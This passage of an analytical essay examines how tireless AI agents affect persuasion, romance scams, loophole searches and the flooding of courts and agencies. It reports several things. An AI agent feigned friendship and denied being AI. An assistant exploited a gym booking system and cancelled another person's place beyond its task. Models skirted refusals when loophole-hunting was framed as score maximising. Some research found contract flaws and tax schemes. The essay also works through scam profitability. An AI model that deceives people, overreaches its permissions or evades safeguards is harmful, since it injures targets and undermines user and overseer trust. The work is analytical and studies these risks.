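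The largest experiments on AI persuasion cover single conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A chat with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

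The most effective instruction to models was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring about long campaigns, since knowledge of the person is one thing an agent gains from weeks of contact. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

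A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. Lin and colleagues published similar results in *Nature* in December 2025, from chats in which a model argued for a presidential candidate. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, these chats moved support by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of that shift remained after a month. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

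*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The models were more persuasive than every group, and their advantage came from speed and volume rather than persistence. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The restricted model kept people talking for about as many turns as the unrestricted one, but made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

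The same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. By then the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

If the effect of one conversation wears off, an AI that doesn't tire could have another. The best test of long-running contact so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks without any persuasion, the voters spent eight weeks in one of three groups. For the first group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever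 the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would make a difference of 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would make a difference of 21 points.

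The covert group, however, received very little persuasion. Four in ten participants never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. Users averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it if the chatbot was arguing for it and 1.8 if it was arguing against. The relevant sentences came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

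The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who had one was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect built up over time.

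This looks like evidence of diminishing returns, but judging from the range of doses alone, I would call it weak, because it compares people who heard about one argument with people who heard about two.

The chatbot was also not persistent in the sense used here, although the trial lasted for weeks. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and it had no instruction to try a different argument if the last one had failed.

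### What a second conversation might add

The effects of persuasion fade, which by itself limits what repetition can achieve. The table shows how much of the original effect remained when researchers went back to participants. The last row comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably.

| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
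|---|---|---|
| Social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| UK political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | 1 month | About a third |
| UK political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |

Suppose that each chat moves someone by 10 points and that 40% of any shift survives a month. If chats take place monthly and their effects add up, the total shift is 10 points after the first chat, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it never exceeds about 16.7. Later chats mostly replace what has faded. More frequent chats would raise that limit if each worked as well as the first, but these experiments don't show whether they would.

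People may also become resistant. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But people who notice persuasion can still be swayed by it. Participants rated the open conversation as far more biased than the covert ones, yet it influenced them far more.

*Talk2AI* (2026) has data on something closer to a persistent persuader. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks, and the dataset records persuasion session by session. In all the experiments above, though, the researchers had recruited people to talk. The harder test would be an agent that contacts people who didn't ask to hear from it, keeps returning after they disagree and changes its approach each time.

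*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a model's effect on people's attitudes did not predict its effect on their behaviour. Supplying facts about an issue was among the best ways to change views but the worst way to get people to sign a petition.

Fraud can succeed even if the persuasion wears off, because the victim only has to act once. In the 2026 contests, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. That would disappoint a charity seeking regular donors, but it wouldn't matter to a fraudster who had already received the money.

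### Why scammers turn people away

Many scam emails tell absurd stories about a fortune in Nigeria, a country that people already associate with scams. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that this helps the scammer. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but every reply starts a long, laborious exchange. A ridiculous story puts off wary people before they can waste the scammer's time, and most of those who still answer are unusually trusting.

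Herley calls a target viable if pursuing them would bring in money. Let d be the share of respondents who are viable, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. The average profit per respondent is:

d × G − (1 − d) × C

This is positive only when:

d > C ÷ (G + C)

If a victim pays $2,000 and a conversation costs $50, a scammer breaks even when 2.5% of conversations end in payment (50 ÷ 2,000). If an AI agent cuts the cost of a conversation to $0.50, this threshold falls to 0.025%. The next table shows the expected profit from 1,000 respondents at each cost.

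| Viable share | Expected victims | Profit at $50 each | Profit at $0.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | $50,000 | $99,500 |
| 2.5% | 25 | $0 | $49,500 |
| 1% | 10 | −$30,000 | $19,500 |
| 0.1% | 1 | −$48,000 | $1,500 |
| 0.025% | 0.25 | −$49,500 | $0 |

Real victims may pay less than $2,000. Starks (2026) reported in *Prosecutors charge Madagascar scammers in NFT-stealing scheme* that US prosecutors have charged six people in Madagascar over a fake-dating scheme that took more than $500,000 from about 800 victims. That is an average of roughly $625 per victim, which would put the thresholds at 8% and 0.08%.

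Scammers who use AI to hold their conversations will probably approach different kinds of people, as well as more of them. A scammer who can easily talk to a thousand doubters has less need for a story that drives doubters away. More plausible stories would then draw in people who would have dismissed the one about a Nigerian fortune, and a few of them would pay.

Most of this saving is in labour, but Herley's model also accounts for scammers getting discouraged. In one of his examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. A scammer has a 37% chance of failing on all of the first 1,000 attempts and losing $20,000. Someone with $10,000 to spend has a 60% chance of running out before the first success. After 500 failures, a scammer can't tell a bad plan from bad luck. Giving up at that point is sensible, and it protects people who would have fallen for later attempts. At $0.50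 per attempt, 1,000 failures cost only $500, so the scammer can afford to keep trying and find out whether the plan works.

### A week of false friendship

Romance-baiting scams involve far more conversation than email scams about a lost fortune. The scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks or months, then steers them to a fake investment site. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could befriend the target.

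Researchers told 22 volunteers that they would spend a week chatting on WhatsApp with two people, but one of the two was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models well behind those of late 2026. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, and volunteers were to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also said they trusted the agent more, and they sent it 70–80% of their messages.

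In a group of 22, those percentages are about ten people and four people. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals, and they recommended a different app from the agent's. Installing an app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. The result supports the claim that an agent can keep up a false friendship for a week, but it gives only a rough idea of how much better the agent would be than a person.

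The agent's designers had to hide its tirelessness, so they made it wait before answering, add small typing errors and go offline at night. It won people over without being available around the clock. Volunteers praised its constant interest in them, which one described as "almost addictive". A person doing this as a job may find it hard to keep up that interest for a week, let alone with dozens of strangers at once. This is probably the clearest advantage a scammer gains from an agent that doesn't get bored.

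When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the friendship continued. Safeguards did not prevent the deception either. When the researchers asked three companies' models, playing the same role, whether they were AI, the models denied it every time. Three commercial content filters identified none of 250 invented romance-baiting conversations as scams, because nearly every message in such a conversation is friendly.

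### Inside the scam compounds

Much of this fraud comes from compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold trafficked workers and force them to chat with victims. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found targets and built trust with them, work that the researchers consider repetitive enough for AI to do. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

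All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they had used ChatGPT every day. They pasted in conversations to get translations, better wording or draft replies. Some compounds were trying out AI-written greetings and having one worker run several AI-assisted chats in parallel. None of the insiders reported an agent handling the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI.

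More recent evidence suggests that scammers have automated more of their work, though people still operate the software. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by a security research nonprofit, analysed two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One could send AI-generated replies across 15 messaging platforms and pass a victim from one scammer to another. The other included a role-play chatbot based on GPT-4. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker who used AI-based software to pose as a Singaporean woman. He chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift and, according to records he smuggled out, targeted about 50,000 in a month.

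The supervisors who watched him carried electric batons. Compounds thus already get around fatigue by brutally forcing people to work when they would otherwise stop. They also keep labour costs low. Even if holding Koorimannil had cost $5,000 a month, that would be ten cents per target, far below the $50 in the example. A compound, like a troll farm, therefore has less to gain from AI than a fraudster working alone.

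We can learn more from court cases about fake video than about automated chat. In October 2026, twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman admitted to a $9 million dating-app fraud that used AI-driven video, according to Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026). Video helps a scammer pass as someone else, but it doesn't replace the weeks of messaging.

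Loss figures don't show how much AI has contributed to fraud. C4ADS reports that recorded US fraud losses rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. But according to Gressel and colleagues, AI models became the scam compounds' main writing tool only in 2024, so something else must explain much of the increase.

### Rivals, decoys and money mules

Cheap agents are available to every scammer, and scammers compete for the same victims. Someone who has lost their savings to one scammer has little left for the next, so each scammer finds fewer viable targets among those who reply. However, Herley suggests that past victims may be more likely to fall for a follow-up scam that promises to recover their money.

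When a smaller share of people would fall for a scam, the number of victims drops more than proportionally, because scammers also have to be pickier about whom they pursue. In one of Herley's examples, cutting that share from one person in 10 to one in 100 reduces the number of victims about 24-fold. Cheaper conversations can offset the need to be picky, but they can't increase the number of people who would fall for the scam. The number of scam messages may therefore grow much faster than the number of victims.

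Public wariness also lowers the viable share, but wariness of AI in particular may not help much. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Some volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment suspected the agent, but nearly all who did accepted its excuses.

Defenders can use tireless agents too. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) analyses AI decoys that pose as victims to collect information about scammers, who try to screen the decoys out. Decoys could also make scams unprofitable, even at $0.50 per conversation. If 0.1% of respondents are viable and decoys grow to 90% of all respondents, the viable share falls to 0.01%, which is too low to break even. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes making automated scam systems use more tokens. Raising the cost of a conversation from $0.50 to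 $5 would raise the viable share needed to break even tenfold, to 0.25%.

Getting hold of the money still takes people. Herley notes that criminals can steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage mules, who move the money on. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed likewise considered the final stage too important to automate.

The costs of closing the deal and moving the money hardly affect which targets are profitable to pursue, because they arise only when someone is about to pay. If they came to $500 per victim, the threshold at $0.50 per conversation would rise only from 0.025% to 0.033%. The number of victims that the closers and mules can handle is a tighter limit. If agents deliver ten times as many people ready to invest, a gang has to find more staff it trusts or concentrate on the richest targets. Extra staff can make mistakes, steal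 from the gang or talk to the police, though Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught.

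## Exhaustive searches for loopholes

A loophole is an action that a system's rules or code allow but that goes against the system's purpose. For example, if a car park makes the first 20 minutes of every visit free and sets no limit on visits, a driver can leave and re-enter all day without paying. Unlike fraud, which needs a victim to respond, exploiting a loophole may need only a gap in the rules or code and someone who looks for it.

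Many loopholes have survived because checking every clause of a contract, or every function of a program, was too dull to be worth the likely reward. Other loopholes take ingenuity to find, because someone could read every line and still not see how the parts combine. Fatigue mainly limited the search for the first kind. An agent that doesn't get bored can read everything straight away, but its persistence helps with the second kind only if repeated tries eventually produce a good idea, as they did in the run on the zeta function.

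### A place in a gym class

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had exploited a gym's booking system for a user who had no wish to hack anything. The user, whom most reports call Andrew, found it a chore to book his morning classes, so he gave the job to an agent running on OpenClaw, the software behind the matplotlib agent. Minutes later, as Schneier recounts in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent reported a way to book classes several weeks ahead, far beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It cancelled the first person's place on the list, which it described as a test, and Andrew moved up to third. He asked the agent to put the person back, but it could not.

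According to Men's Fitness, the booking software checked whether a user had permission to make a reservation but apparently not whether they had permission to cancel one. Trying to cancel another customer's booking is a routine security test that takes little ingenuity. The flaw had probably survived because hardly anyone would look for it just to get a place in an exercise class, and a person who finds booking tedious is unlikely to spend an evening probing the software.

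The case is weak evidence about persistence, since the agent needed only minutes. It matters more because no malicious user was involved. Conscience and the fear of arrest restrain people who are deciding whether to do harm, so they could not restrain Andrew, who never decided to remove anyone.

The story also depends heavily on Andrew's own account. Many readers were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says that neither Anthropic, whose model ran the agent, nor the booking software's developer had responded to requests for comment. Willison (2026) names the model as Opus 4.6, which was not Anthropic's newest. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies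 would usually refuse to do this.

### What it costs to look everywhere

Smart contracts give a better idea of what coverage costs. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds and moves money automatically. Anyone can read the code of many of these contracts, and no person has to approve a payment, so an attacker who finds a flaw can use it to take money directly. In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran agents against 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They selected these from 9.4 million new contracts on one blockchain, keeping tokens with recent trades, verified public code and at least $1,000 available for trading. All the attacks took place in a simulator.

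Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined every contract once. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. For GPT-5, the cheaper of the two, the whole scan cost $3,476, which gives:

- cost per contract: $3,476 ÷ 2,849 = $1.22
- cost per flaw found: $3,476 ÷ 2 = $1,738
- revenue per flaw: $3,694 ÷ 2 = $1,847

The profit was therefore $109 per flaw, or $218 for the whole scan.

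Both flaws were oversights. In one contract, the developers had left the read-only keyword off a function meant to estimate rewards, so the function added tokens to the user's balance every time it ran. The other contract let people launch new tokens. If a token's creator had not named anyone to receive its trading fees, anybody could claim them.

These mistakes are easy to understand, but a person would have had to read about 1,400 contracts to find each one. If an auditor spent an hour on each contract at $50 an hour, the search would cost about $71,000 per flaw. No professional would do that for $1,847. Hobbyists don't have to pay wages, so tedium probably deterred them more than cost did.

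The agent's profit is too small to rely on. Without the larger flaw, worth about $2,500, the scan would have lost more than $2,000. Because the scan found only two flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run cost per flaw is wide, from about $500 to $14,000. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall because attackers can skip unpromising contracts and newer models need fewer tokens. They estimate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same money as six months earlier.

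The rewards are also very uneven. Xiao and colleagues tested agents on contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, and two flaws accounted for 92% of the money the agents could have taken. The amount depended on how much money the contract held, and more complex flaws did not pay noticeably better. One ordinary oversight in a contract holding a lot of money could therefore pay for thousands of fruitless scans.

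This supports the argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that cheap AI agents make it worthwhile to attack obscure software as well as widely used systems. Attackers have concentrated on widely used systems because building an attack costs about the same however many people use the software.

### Sixty hours on one target

Money can also pay for a long search of a single target. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its stated sender. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. They included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

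Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and HAWK was not yet in use.

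The same $100,000 would pay for about 82,000 smart-contract scans. At the rate Xiao and colleagues found, those scans would reveal about 58 flaws, most of them probably minor.

Finding the mathematical weakness in HAWK took both ingenuity and a broad search. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would follow if someone could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in the scheme, but left open whether anyone could. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics. Two of the model's agents explored the key idea. One dismissed it too early as infeasible and the other made it work, an advantage that came from running more than one agent rather than from persistence.

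Anthropic also had the model attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model responded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and a researcher had to tell it to keep looking. It then worked for days and produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one, though the full cipher remains secure.

### Loopholes in law

Law contains far more clauses than any one person will read. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, ask whether AI could find serious flaws in it. The name comes from software, where a zero-day is a flaw that the people responsible don't yet know about. A legal zero-day has to meet five conditions:

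1. It is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact.
2. It takes effect at once, without a court case or an official's decision.
3. It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count.
4. It seriously disrupts government or some other part of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to put right.

The main example is a clause in Australia's constitution that has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017, people realised that it disqualified sitting members, including the Deputy Prime Minister, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. Anyone could have read the clause during the previous 116 years, but finding out whom it disqualified meant comparing it with other countries' citizenship laws and individual politicians' backgrounds, which was probably more tedious than difficult.

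Sadler and Sherburn tested whether AI models could find flaws that lawyers had put into real legislation. The lawyers made small changes that would stop the legislation from working. In one case, a lawyer narrowed some definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct it should have prohibited. The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time and the worst 1.85%. The margin of error on the best score was larger than the score. The lawyers had shortened the legislation, which made the task easier than searching real law, but the test accepted only one answer per puzzle. All six models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

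Tax law gives people a stronger motive to search. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 known US tax schemes, mostly from a public Internal Revenue Service (IRS) register, and gave models several tasks based on them.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Fill in one missing step of a known scheme | The best results matched the original step slightly more than half the time |
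| Reject 36 schemes that the researchers had deliberately broken | o3 wrongly accepted 12 as viable, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14, Claude 4 accepted 20 and Llama 3.3 accepted 31 |
| Devise a scheme from the relevant law, facts and goals | 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes worked fully, and 7 of Claude 3.5's |

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. Several parties own a fund that makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns the largest share, and the taxpayer deducts most of the loss. The other parties then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share. When the fund sells the winning bet, the taxpayer owes tax on only a small part of the gain.

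The smart-contract agents could run an attack in the simulator and see whether their balance rose. The tax models had no such test, and their grades for complete schemes agreed poorly with a human expert's. US tax lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, so if an agent wrote a thousand schemes overnight, checking them would cost its user a huge amount.

Wealthy taxpayers already pay lawyers to look for loopholes, so cheaper searches should matter more to people who could never afford that advice.

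Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, offer a rough way to separate the effect of making many attempts from the effect of learning. They reconstructed 32 real sets of rules as they stood before the responsible authorities or companies closed known loopholes. They then asked an open-weight model for strategies that would score well under those rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. After training on its own scores, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. A copy without this training found 54% in the same number of attempts.

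Training therefore added only 7 percentage points to what repetition achieved. Training did better on 20 invented sets of rules (52% to 44%), but repetition did better when the researchers moved those rules into fictional worlds (61% to 52%). The historical loopholes are public, so the model's original training data may have included some of them. Even so, the results suggest that finding many of the loopholes in real rules takes persistence more than exceptional ability.

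AI models' safeguards gave little protection in this experiment. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to achieve the best score. In Badhe's *LegalSim* (2025), agents trained on simulated lawsuits found sequences of valid moves, such as demands for documents, that drove up the other side's costs. Each move is legal, so a filter that looks for illegal requests would not block it.

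### Literal code and slow statutes

A computer carries out whatever its code permits, so the gym's server could not reject the cancellation on the ground that the waiting list was supposed to be fair. A judge, however, can reject a reading that defeats a law's purpose. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore distinguish between viable and correct tax schemes. A viable scheme has enough legal basis that the taxpayer may avoid penalties, while a correct one would also survive in court. Many schemes are viable but not correct, and the taxpayers who use them hope not to be audited. Judges can protect a law's purpose only in cases that reach them, and even then they may decide that they must follow its wording, as they did in the Australian citizenship dispute.

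Code is usually easier to repair. A developer can often add a missing permission check within a day, and an online service can apply it for every customer at once. Smart contracts are an exception because, as CyberInsider notes, nobody can alter them after deployment.

Statutes can take decades to repair. Liu and colleagues give the example of US drug patents. Drug companies could delay a cheaper generic competitor with several 30-month stays until Congress limited them to one in 2003. Some companies also paid competitors to stay off the market. The Supreme Court opened those deals to challenge under antitrust law in 2013, but a bill to ban them outright was still not law in 2026. The same was true of bills against product hopping, in which a company moves patients to a slightly different version of a drug before generic competition arrives.

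A repair can also fail because it changes only the wording. Liu and colleagues ran five of their simulations for 100 rounds and added a new rule whenever the model found a loophole. The model kept finding more, and some were the same trick reworded to comply with the new rule. In most of these simulations, the highest scores came early, so later loopholes were often less valuable. Across all 32 real sets of rules, making penalties up to 20 times heavier delayed the first discovery but barely reduced the number of loopholes the model eventually found.

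### Searching before attackers do

Defenders can run the same searches first. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that they must. In response to the gym case, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advised developers to scan their own software for flaws, including with AI.

Searching for flaws costs a system's owner less than it costs an attacker. A developer can check one smart contract for $1.22, while an attacker who doesn't know which contracts are flawed spends about $1,738 per flaw found. The developer can also search before release, when there is nothing to steal.

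However, a scan that finds nothing gives only limited reassurance. Ten models, with eight tries each, together exploited only 207 of 405 contracts that real attackers had already exploited. A developer who relied on those models could have missed about half of such flaws. Owners have to repeat the search as models improve, because attackers will have the better models too.

Whether the search prevents harm depends on who owns the system, who pays and how fast a fix can arrive.

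| System | Who can fix it | Who pays for the search | When a fix can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-booking software | Its developer | The developer, although gyms and their members bear much of the harm | Probably within days, once the developer acts |
| Smart contract | Its developer, before deployment | The developer or a volunteer | Often never, after deployment |
| HAWK | Its designers | Anthropic, in this case | Before anyone relied on it |
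| US tax law | Congress, and courts in some cases | The government or researchers | Often after years |

Xiao and colleagues found that defenders can discover a flaw first and still fail to prevent an attack if they cannot reach anyone able to act on it. They wrote to the developers of the first flawed contract and got no reply, though an anonymous volunteer later rescued the money. They could find no way to contact the developer of the second, and four days after their agent discovered the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

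The search of HAWK went much better. Anthropic told the designers in June, before it published the attack, and the US selection process exists to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme. But the search cost $100,000, which few designers of an unused scheme could afford. The available fix, doubling the key size, would restore the intended security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

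Defenders can take longer to check a result than to find it. Claude took about a week to develop the attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. An attacker who can try a flaw on a live system, as the gym agent did, doesn't need to understand it first.

Loopholes in a law are easiest to fix before the bill passes, when legislators can still amend its wording. Two of the 36 tax schemes came from flaws in the wording of one tax bill passed in 2017, and a search of the draft might have caught them. Researchers have begun to build tools for this. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that helps lawmakers find and close gaps in tax law. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) uses a language model to translate tax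 provisions into formal rules, then checks them for contradictions with a logic program, because language models alone did not find contradictions reliably enough.

Searching for loopholes first helps less with laws already in force. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their schemes to IRS researchers but published only five, partly to avoid helping people who want to minimise their taxes. Tax advisers can run similar searches and sell a scheme as soon as they find one. The IRS cannot rewrite the tax code, so until Congress or a court closes the loophole, it has to find and challenge each taxpayer who uses the scheme, which takes auditors' time.

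## Wearing down auditors, reviewers and public offices

Courts, benefit offices, auditors and volunteer software maintainers all have to check what other people send them. Senders' fatigue used to help keep this work manageable, since someone who had spent a weekend writing a ten-page complaint was unlikely to write another the next day. An AI agent can keep writing complaints for the sender without tiring, but the people who check them still get tired.

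A dishonest sender can resubmit a bad file until somebody wrongly approves it. A large volume of submissions can also exhaust the people checking them, so that they make more mistakes or fall behind. This can happen even when every submission is honest, because honest applications take as long to read as dishonest ones.

### Twenty tries at an audit

Suppose an auditor wrongly passes a bad file 5% of the time. If someone resubmits the file 20 times and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

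Repeated checks are often not independent. An auditor who spotted a forged invoice in March will probably recognise it in April. Suppose that one auditor in 20 always overlooks a certain flaw and the other 19 always catch it. Someone who submits a forgery with that flaw 20 times has a 5% chance of getting it through at least once if the same randomly chosen auditor checks every submission, and a 64% chance if each submission goes to an auditor chosen at random. An office is therefore unusually easy to beat by persistence if it hands each file to whoever is free without showing them earlier rejections. Offices also tend to give reasons for a rejection so that honest applicants can correct their mistakes, and an agent can use those reasons to improve a forgery.

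Suppose an auditor works eight hours a day and spends half an hour on each of 16 files. If 48 files arrive every day, the auditor can either cut the time to ten minutes each or fall behind by 32 files, or two days' work, every day. If hurrying raises the chance of wrongly passing a bad file from 5% to 15%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent resubmissions passes rises to 96%. Other people's bad files also get through more often.

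### Eighty-four surges in demand

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for signs that this is already happening. They define flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

A search using AI models covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries and produced 2,288 candidate services. To enter the dataset, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions. In 58 of them, government officials themselves attributed the change to AI.

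The dataset can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for volume, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT existed. The method probably also misses many surges, because an official can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a form with short boxes.

In 87% of the cases, people had used AI to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply and then handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some letters to German courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

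Research on bureaucracy divides the burdens of dealing with government into learning the rules, completing the paperwork and coping with the emotional toll of repeated contact. The emotional toll is the closest of the three to the fatigue that used to limit misuse, and an AI agent that handled every rejection and follow-up call would remove much of it. But the cases so far mostly involve AI reducing the labour and skill that paperwork takes. A person still has to decide to send each letter, and can still get fed up.

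Most senders seem to have acted in good faith. Some sought personal gain, and a few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass requests for government records or mass challenges to voters' registrations. heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority* links chatbots to a sharp rise in submissions to Berlin's data protection authority. The authority received 8,436 submissions between January and November 2025, of which 5,772 were requests for advice.

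The impact has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but less strain than some earlier mass-comment campaigns caused, and they think operational collapse is unlikely. They see the greatest risk in services that offer money but whose complexity has deterred many people from claiming it, such as tax refunds and court claims. This complexity was a latent structural constraint in Surden's sense, though it did not always go unnoticed. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past claim numbers. If agents help everyone entitled to benefits to claim them, the budget could run short without any fraud.

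### Germany's social courts

The German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, are among the more serious cases. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026), bringing a case rarely costs anything and doesn't require a lawyer. The newspaper cites a survey in which lawsuits rose by 10% in 2025 and emergency applications, which ask for a quick provisional ruling, rose by 47%.

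Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* gives unusually detailed figures for one of these courts.

| Duisburg social court | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lawsuits | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10% |
| New emergency applications | 705 | 1,080 | +53% |
| Cases completed | 11,275 | 10,375 | −8% |
| Cases open at the end of the year | 10,831 | 11,305 | +4% |
| Average length of a lawsuit | 14.8 months | 13.65 months | −8% |

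The court largely attributes the jump in emergency applications to AI. Many came from people without a lawyer, who used free chatbots to get around a language barrier or the shortage of lawyers specialising in this field. Judges found the letters so long that the legal point was hard to find, and some of the letters relied on invented laws and judgments.

However, the court received fewer cases in 2025 than in any year from 2016 to 2021. It also had fewer judges. New cases per full-time judge rose by 21% from 2024, to 369, but the figure had been 362 in 2020. Each judge completed about 353 cases, compared with 360 the year before, so the drop in completed cases came mostly from having fewer judges rather than slower ones. These figures show rising pressure but little sign that the judges were worn out. (Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in "caseload" at some German social courts. Judging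 by Duisburg, that may describe emergency applications rather than all cases.)

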